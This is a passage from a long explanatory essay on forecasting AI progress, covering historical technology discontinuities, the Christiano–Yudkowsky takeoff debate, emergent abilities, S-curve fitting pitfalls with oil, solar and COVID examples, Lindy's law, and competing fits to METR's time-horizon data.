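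The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had no special interest in jumps. He read briefly about each technology and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had jumps he rated as big. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, he estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, clear jump at some point, and that the chance of one in any given year is about 1% for those technologies. For AI he raised these figures to about 30% and 2%, without a formal method.

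Sempere relied on his own judgement instead of measured trends, and he suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would see too many of them. Critics also disputed individual cases. For example, he counted the MOSFET, a type of transistor, as a discontinuity, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, and the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate when they appeared. His list also mixes narrow products with broad fields such as robotics, and a broad field has more places for a jump to occur.

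The main problem with using Sempere's estimate to forecast AGI is timing, because a jump at some point in a technology's history is far more likely than a jump in a particular decade. With his higher figures for AI, the chance of a large, clear jump within ten years is 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 5%. The chance that it comes just as AI approaches human level is even lower.

### The argument over AI

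Base rates can't settle whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or chess programs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this question in writing in September 2021, starting from Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Christiano expects AI's impact to grow continuously, though quickly. Yudkowsky thinks AI may go from modest effects to overwhelming power with almost nothing in between.

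Christiano argues that if a capability is valuable, many people will compete to build it, and someone will build a slightly worse version first because it is easier. On this view, if training an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain sum, then training one that could only transform the world was almost certainly worth half that sum six months earlier.

Yudkowsky agrees that a weaker version will come first, but not that it must come early enough to matter. The first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago, reached criticality in 1942. An hour earlier, it was almost critical. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, practically none are left after 10,000 generations, whereas if it has 1.001 times as many, their number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks AI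 that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, and that the last system below it might come a month or even an hour before the first one above it. Christiano instead expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, so that the first doublings of its impact take something like a year.

Christiano's argument also depends on the slightly worse AI being almost as useful. Yudkowsky objects that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of humans' impact on the environment. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. A system that lacks one essential piece may be nearly useless, and it can suddenly start to work when someone adds that piece.

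Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting apes for usefulness. A trait can change abruptly if nothing is selecting for it, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness. The AI Impacts data give this some support. The 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. Such features are often not what the product is mainly for. But AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and the size of a ship or tower may jump because a single rich customer wants a very big one. Yudkowsky argues that the comparison with chimpanzees matters whatever evolution was selecting for, because it proves that a fairly small change in design can produce ability in many fields at once.

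They also disagree about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a top human player at Go in 2016. Yudkowsky says it contained little new technology and still broke the trend. Christiano expects the trend would look normal after accounting for how much more money and staff DeepMind used, though he admits he doesn't know the details. If he is right, the jump was in spending, which is harder to repeat in an industry that already spends as much as it can. He gives a similar answer about the Wright brothers in a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues. He says their aircraft needed much improvement before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry in the process. He also thinks few people were working on flight because so much improvement was needed.

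The main question is whether AGI depends on an idea that a large, well-funded industry could still be missing. In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out bad, improve gradually, and speed up programming considerably before AI became overwhelming. The gradual rise in METR's time horizons since then fits his view better than Yudkowsky's expectation of "various jumps". But it is weak evidence about the later period, which Yudkowsky said his more confident claims were about.

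Christiano proposed a test in 2018. If progress is continuous, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year.

Progress could pass this test and still feel sudden. An example in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. The table below puts human output at a constant 100:

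| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and would more than double if ordinary growth in human output were included. It then doubles again in one year. This meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, although AI goes from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, uses "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasts decades or centuries.

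Christiano has estimated about a 30% chance that world output will double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling. Yudkowsky expects the result to support his view, but partly for reasons unrelated to sudden progress. He thinks that regulation and slow adoption will keep the economy on its old trend however good AI becomes. World output is therefore a poor way to detect a jump in AI capability.

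### Have there been jumps in AI?

The best-known claim of sudden progress in language models concerns "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. In arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

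Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily at digits, but a test that gives no partial credit makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

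This does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then began to improve, even with smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice. For example, a bank cannot use a transfer with only nine of ten digits correct. Someone trying to predict such a jump can track the underlying skill, as with the speed of rockets before 1957. These studies plot ability against a model's size or training. They do not measure how many years early an ability arrived, so their jumps are not discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense.

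Time horizons can be compared with an earlier trend. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the year's progress in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached just over two. Greenblatt found no very large jumps, even though companies had scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with a historical average of about 210, but the faster pace could have been a one-time bump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, six months after GPT-5, was months rather than years ahead of the pace he expected.

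AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for even a moderate discontinuity is not much use for a trend this fast. The eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had considered possible would have been less than two doublings above GPT-5, or about one year of progress at the historical rate. A ten-year jump from GPT-5 would have been about 17 doublings, enough for an AI to complete tasks that take a person almost 200 years of full-time work. AI could go from helping with research to doing it in a jump much smaller than that.

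ARC-AGI-3 looks like a better candidate for a jump. The ARC Prize Foundation released this test in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. The best AI system scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra got this score with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

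The test was new, so the only trend available is the rise over the first interval, from March to July, when the best of these scores gained about 7 points a month. At that rate, the further gain of 32.5 points by September would have taken a little over four months. It took six weeks, so Astra was about three months early. But percentage scores follow an S-curve even when ability rises steadily. Under the logistic formula that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, Astra's gain was almost exactly in line with the first interval. One interval is a poor basis for a trend, and scores near zero make the estimate especially unreliable. The rise was extremely fast, but these data cannot show whether it was a discontinuity.

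A new test may also appear just as AI systems become able to do its tasks, and companies may start to work on a skill because a prominent test now measures it. For both reasons, a steep rise on one new test is much weaker evidence of a jump in general ability than a rise across many tests.

### What a jump would do to the date of AGI

In 1986 the warmest known superconductor worked at about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero), and the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 115 more years to find a superconductor that worked at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant. The accepted theory also seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin.

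A flat trend is weak evidence of a long wait if one discovery can cover the whole distance. How weak depends on how often such discoveries occur, so anyone forecasting AI breakthroughs has to estimate that frequency. In 26 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, there was no clear jump of more than 100 years of progress. The superconductor case is therefore a reason to give some probability to early dates for AGI, but not to ignore the trend.

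In Greenblatt's forecast, the possibility of a jump mostly affected the early dates. He wrote in 2025 that most scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 now required a breakthrough that broke the trend. After a year without very large jumps, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from about 50% to 45%.

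A jump also leaves people less time to prepare. Take the invented forecaster who saw horizons double every four months, from one hour now, and expected 40-hour tasks in about 21 months. If a new model suddenly reached eight hours, that would be three doublings, or a one-year jump, and only about nine months would remain. A forecaster who expected linear progress of half an hour every four months would call the same event a jump of almost five years and would still expect to wait 21 more years. If the first forecaster were right, people who plan to prepare once AI gets close would have lost a year, with no earlier change in the trend to alert them.

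Some of that warning can come from other measurements. Rocket speeds and aeroplane ranges were improving publicly before either technology set an Atlantic record, and a language model's digit-by-digit accuracy rises before it can do long sums. There was no comparable warning for superconductors, because nobody was tracking a quantity that was approaching the threshold.

Progress may also stay faster after a jump. After the 1987 discovery, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. AI Impacts found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump equal to one year of progress at the old rate should move the expected date of AGI closer by more than a year.

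## Can a slowdown be predicted before it begins?

A slowdown in AI progress would delay AGI. Progress must slow eventually because no growth continues forever, and people often cite this as a reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate AI trends. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this an annoying talking point, though he agrees that it is technically true. But someone who knows only that growth must stop cannot say whether it will stop before AI reaches human level or long afterwards.

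Forecasters usually can't predict when a slowdown will begin by fitting an S-curve to the record so far and reading off its inflection point and ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling.

### Two curves that start alike

The table compares two logistic curves that both start at 1 with a growth rate of k = 0.7 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows exponential growth at the same rate.

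| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| 7 | 58 | 118 | 134 |
| 10 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

One ceiling is ten times as high as the other, but at year 3 the curves are only about 6% apart. Ordinary measurement error or a slightly different growth rate could hide that gap. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and k = 0.68 stays within 2% of the first curve for all three years, but at year 10 it reaches 473, compared with 92 for the first curve.

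At year 3, the term that slows logistic growth, 1 − y/L, is 0.92 for the lower ceiling and 0.99 for the higher one. A forecaster has to detect this small difference without knowing the growth rate k exactly. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study of a growth model in which early data were sensitive to k but hardly at all to the ceiling L. After the inflection point, the reverse was true.

Perfect measurements would solve this problem if the process were certain to be logistic, since three exact points are enough to determine such a curve. But forecasters rarely know the formula in advance. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of a different S-curve:

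y' = k y × min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two values. Until y reaches half the ceiling, this term equals exactly 1 and growth is exponential. With k = 0.7 and ceilings of 100 and 1,000, the two curves are identical until year 5.6, when the one with the lower ceiling reaches 50 and begins to slow. No measurements taken before then, however many or precise, could distinguish them. At year 10 they are at about 100 and 828.

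Real processes can behave like this when whatever eventually limits growth has no effect early on. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic among two groups, one with 10% of the population and one with 90%. In one version, 80% of the larger group is immune. In the other, nobody in that group is immune, but its members take ten days to become infectious. With suitable values for the smaller group, the two versions produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge strongly. A similar problem arises with new technologies, because the first buyers are often enthusiasts, and sales to them may give no information about how many other people will want the product.

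### Why fitted curves bend too early

When early data leave the ceiling open, fitted ceilings tend to be too low, and fitted inflection points tend to land near the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates and found that, until the true inflection point arrived, the estimated one kept moving forward with the date of the forecast. They also observed that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so such an estimate implies that the slowdown begins at the date of the forecast.

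Forecasts of COVID-19 had this problem. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October and infect about 14 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote about this forecast in 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times the predicted total.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had fitted S-curves almost daily for 22 years, had already reached a similar conclusion in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He warned that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times, weighting the points differently, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he noted was within the expected error.

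Modis also suggested in 2007 that Microsoft might already have earned about half of all the revenue it ever would. On the curve he favoured, that would put its yearly revenue close to its peak. Microsoft's revenue was about $51 billion that year and more than $280 billion in 2025. He had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed fundamentally, and its move into cloud computing may qualify, but such a broad exception makes the forecast hard to test.

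Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias by simulating adoption curves with a known ceiling, cutting the data off at different stages, and fitting an S-curve to each truncated record, with 10,000 simulations per stage. When the data covered only the first 5% of the curve, the median fitted ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and the median fit put the inflection point seven years away when it was actually ten. The bias persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve, but the estimated growth rate was about right at every stage.

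Those figures come from a method that matched the noise in the simulated data. When Wagenvoort used non-linear least squares, a standard method that did not match the noise, the median estimate at 5% was less biased, at 0.7 times the true ceiling. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling, so a single fit was almost useless. He also developed a correction that simulates how much the fit is likely to underestimate the ceiling and scales the estimate up. It works well in simulations but depends on knowing what kind of curve and noise produced the data, and he describes its application to solar power and electric cars as exploratory.

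The bias is not always in the same direction. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted logistic curves to data on home solar panels, leaving out more and more of the latest months. As expected, the estimated ceiling stabilized only once the data extended past the peak in new installations. But the early estimates erred in a different direction from those in a previous study, perhaps because the two used different models or fitting methods. Sandberg and colleagues think an early estimate can be too high if growth meets strong resistance at low levels. Forecasters therefore can't correct an early fit just by raising its ceiling.

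### How much of the curve is enough?

Fits become much more reliable later in the curve. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the study's figures as 40,000 fits and 95% confidence.

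To use this result, a forecaster must already know that half the curve has passed. A value of 50 is half of the curve if the ceiling is 100 but only a twentieth of it if the ceiling is 1,000. The forecaster can't tell which is true from the fit, because an early fit tends to put the halfway point at the present, wherever it really is. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to a rule of thumb from COVID-19 research that forecasts become reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. They would trust such a rule only if the ceiling came from independent evidence.

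Waiting until the yearly gains have clearly shrunk provides better evidence, but by then the slowdown has begun. The slowdown may also be temporary, because a new technology could soon take over, as in the earlier example of stacked S-curves.

### Oil and solar power

Oil production seems well suited to S-curve forecasting, because oil is finite and companies have long recorded their output. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that cumulative production would follow an S-curve, so yearly production would follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point. He predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000.

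World oil production did not peak when predicted. Sandberg and colleagues compiled later forecasts and found that forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while output kept rising. These forecasters were right that oil is finite and that extraction must eventually become too expensive, but wrong about when production would peak.

Hubbert's forecast for the United States was much better. Output there peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades. He started from estimates that the country would ultimately yield 150 to 200 billion barrels and worked out when production would have to turn down, without relying on a bend in the production data. Adding a third to the total delayed the predicted peak by only about five years, so he did not need to know the total precisely.

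Hubbert used the same approach for the world, but geologists had explored much less of it, and his estimate of the total proved far too low. His US limit applied only to oil that companies could extract with the methods he had in mind, and by 2018 fracturing shale rock had lifted US output above its 1970 level. A forecaster can therefore be right about when one method will reach its limit and still be wrong about the long-run trend.

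Year after year, the International Energy Agency also predicted in its *World Energy Outlook* that the solar power market would flatten, but the market kept growing. Alexander reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these forecasts with actual installations. Wagenvoort cites research showing that solar forecasts in energy scenarios were often 10 to 20 times too pessimistic. Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from 3% in 2020 to 7% in 2024.

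The large energy models contain limits that their builders chose, such as maximum growth rates and minimum costs, so biased curve fitting does not explain most of this error. Nearly all the major models set a minimum that kept the cost of solar plants at about €1 per watt or more in 2050, although the average cost was already slightly below that in 2019.

Alexander picked the solar case because the forecasts failed. His other examples are UN projections of birth rates and an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's AI data in early 2026. A list of failures cannot show how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong, because nobody has made a comparable count of the successes. Oil output measures extraction and solar installations measure adoption, and both may slow for different reasons than a technology's performance does.

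### Lindy's law

Alexander suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the start of the present era of AI, in which companies have improved models by making them larger, to 2019. That makes it seven years old, so he expects it to last about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

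The calculation assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend lasts T years in total, the share that has passed, 7/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least t more years, T must be at least 7 + t, so the share that has passed must be no more than 7/(7 + t). Therefore

probability of lasting at least t more years = 7/(7 + t)

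For two more years this gives 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for an earlier end. Other periods work the same way:

| Years from now | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

Seven years is the median, so the trend is as likely to end before then as after. It is not the mean, although Alexander writes "on average". The formula gives the trend a 10% chance of lasting more than 63 further years and a 1% chance of lasting more than 693. Such long lifetimes are likely enough to make the mean infinite.

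The answer also depends heavily on the starting date, which Lindy's law does not determine and which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, it is 14 years old, and the law gives it a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. If a new trend began with reasoning models in late 2024, it is two years old, and the chance is 50%.

It is also doubtful that today is a random moment in the trend's life. People start asking how long a trend will last once it has become conspicuous, which may happen at a particular stage. And "end" here means any change in the trend's shape, including an acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown within two years should be lower than 22%, though the formula can't be used to calculate how much lower.

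Reasoning from ignorance can also give contradictory answers about when a slowdown will start. Sandberg and colleagues show that someone who knows nothing about the ceiling of an S-curve could reasonably guess that it is twice the current level. On a logistic curve, that would put the inflection point at today, so the slowdown would start now. Lindy's law applies much the same reasoning to time, and suggests that a trend that has lasted seven years will last about seven more. If the quantity doubles every year, it would grow another 128-fold before slowing.

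Alexander uses Lindy's law mainly to shift the burden of proof. If someone is confident that AI progress will stop before it reaches some worrying level, he wants either a model of what drives progress or a reason to reject Lindy's law as the default. That is fair, but it applies equally to people who are confident that the trend will continue. If a forecast of AGI needs the trend to hold for five more years, the chance of that under Lindy's law would be only 58%.

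### What a measured limit adds

Hubbert's American forecast worked because he had evidence about the limit that did not come from the production curve. In an epidemic, the size of the population is such evidence, because it caps the number of people who can be infected. If epidemiologists also know how many people each patient infects at the start (R0), they can estimate when the epidemic will start to shrink. In the simplest model, this happens once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has been infected, which is two thirds if R0 is 3. But estimates of R0 are poor at the beginning of a new epidemic, when they would be most useful.

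Knowing the growth rate may also help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy measurements of a logistic curve before its inflection point and used them to estimate the ceiling, whose true value was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. The accuracy is probably due partly to their starting assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, because the middle of that range is the true value.

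Even a rough measurement of the ceiling can go a long way. For a logistic curve that starts at y0, the time until the inflection point is

ln(L/y0 − 1)/k

In the example with k = 0.7, the inflection point comes at 6.6 years for a ceiling of 100 and 9.9 years for a ceiling of 1,000, so raising the ceiling tenfold delays the slowdown by only 3.3 years. When the ceiling is far above the starting level, doubling it delays the inflection point by about one doubling time. A forecaster who knows the ceiling to within a factor of two can therefore date the slowdown to within about one doubling time, if the growth rate and the shape of the curve are right.

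Nobody has measured a ceiling on what AI systems can do, but forecasters can measure some limits on their inputs, such as chips, electricity and money. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models doubled every six months, and engineers showed that the available electricity could support eight times as much computing power as today. That would allow three more doublings, so growth at this pace would have to end within 18 months, or within 12 to 24 months if the engineers were wrong by a factor of two. Performance could keep rising after that.

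## Is AI progress exponential, S-shaped or accelerating?

Because no one has measured a ceiling on AI progress, forecasters judge its shape mainly from past performance, most often METR's time horizons. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's paper, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% horizon was about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

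Growth then seemed to speed up. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a suite with more long tasks and remeasured 14 models on it. By these measurements, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table lists some of METR's estimates on the new suite.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
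|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The new tasks may explain part of the faster growth. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old suite and more than an hour longer on the new one. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at the recent pace it delays any given threshold by about a month.

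Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, the figure Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Ten doublings would take 2.4 years at 89 days each, 3.3 years at four months and 5.8 years at seven months.

METR had few long tasks to check the recent trend with. METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original series took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six of them took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore have raised its model's horizon noticeably by training it for such contests. The new suite has more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only about 5 of the roughly 30 longest and relied on estimates for the rest.

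The recent models also solved most of the long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January 2026 she had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, which was already more than the seven-month trend implied. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out and solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

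METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and in November METR extended the record with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The November results give no sign that progress on checkable tasks has levelled off, but work that needs judgment may follow a different curve.

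### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support an S-curve about as well as an exponential. The note, from the University of Pennsylvania, later became a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original horizons for 15 models, minimising the average squared error. Each model was the best available when it came out, and they ranged from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this account progress had begun to slow eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

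Ge and colleagues then proposed a reason for the slowdown. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, learn through extra training to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Here γ1 and γ2 are constants, and the base and reasoning terms each follow their own logistic curve over time. For a model without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. They chose multiplication because reasoning cannot work without a strong base model and makes one much more useful. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this view, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too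 expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall curve rising.

They also proved a theorem about multiplied S-curves. Suppose that capability is the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points come at equal intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is again the logistic function. If α is at least 2, f grows roughly like e^(kx) up to time 0. Between the first and last inflection points, f keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. After the last inflection point, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

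This is because the percentage growth rates of multiplied quantities add. Each logistic curve contributes a rate of about 1 well before its inflection point and about 0 well after it. If two curves have inflection points at times 4 and 8, their combined growth rate is about 2 at time 0, 1 at time 6 and 0.02 at time 12.

The plateau in the theorem follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies. If researchers kept adding new ones, the product could keep growing. Ge and colleagues note that exponential progress in their model ends only if breakthroughs stop.

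The theorem also fits poorly with the shorter doubling times since 2024. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate always falls, so the growth rate of a product of such curves must fall too, and its doubling time must get longer. The fitted formula can explain the acceleration, but only because its reasoning term switches on partway through, which represents the arrival of a new technology.

### How the fitted S-curve fared

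The single S-curve looks far better than METR's exponential on the paper's own measure of error, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The version that multiplies two S-curves has a typical error of about 14 minutes.

However, these errors come from the same data that Ge and colleagues used to fit the curves, so they do not measure how well the curves predict. Measuring errors in minutes also gives recent models almost all the weight. Putting GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of 4 minutes would add 16 to the sum of squared errors, while putting GPT-5's 10% too low would add almost 190. The S-curve can therefore fit the whole period from 2019 to 2023 badly with little effect on its total error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and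 colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

In 2025, the horizons rose almost linearly in minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's values on the old suite as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5, released in April, July and August. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so a fit dominated by these models tends to put the inflection point among them. As with the early fits to epidemics, such a fit is weak evidence of a slowdown.

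The fitted curve implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. The curve must have been near 100 minutes on 6 June 2025, since that date lies between the releases of o3 and Grok 4 and the fit's typical error is small. The implied ceiling is twice that, or between three and four hours.

The single S-curve failed within months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in their data. In a January 2026 note, METR put its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, already above the curve's ceiling, though the confidence interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. Unlike the Opus 4.5 estimate, these two come from the new suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at a little over five hours, less than half the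 estimate for Opus 4.6 and a third of the minimum for Mythos.

The version with two multiplied S-curves has not yet been tested as clearly. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. Under this version, both curves would have passed theirs by June 2026, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold from then on. If it doubled every four months, it would reach that limit by about February 2027.

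Ge and colleagues offered the S-curve to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential improvement plausible. The later data do not refute their point about fragility. METR's exponential had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, but an S-curve far below its ceiling would have fitted almost as well. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos are strong evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but they provide almost no evidence about whether there is one at a few thousand hours.

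### Different shapes, same data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point about fragility more rigorously. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates, whereas the post fits both together. As in the ECI, each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. In the post, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, plus a random amount, and a model's ability depends on its release date.

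The author tried four shapes for ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, because a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. All four shapes fitted METR's newer data, and predicted results left out of the fit, about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals. The author links the 125-year level to the automated coder in forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

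| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Superexponential in this fit | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
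| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Fitting a quadratic curve instead of a straight line moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by more than two and a half years. An S-curve gives neither date. As the author warns, all the intervals are too narrow because the method treats the human times as exact.

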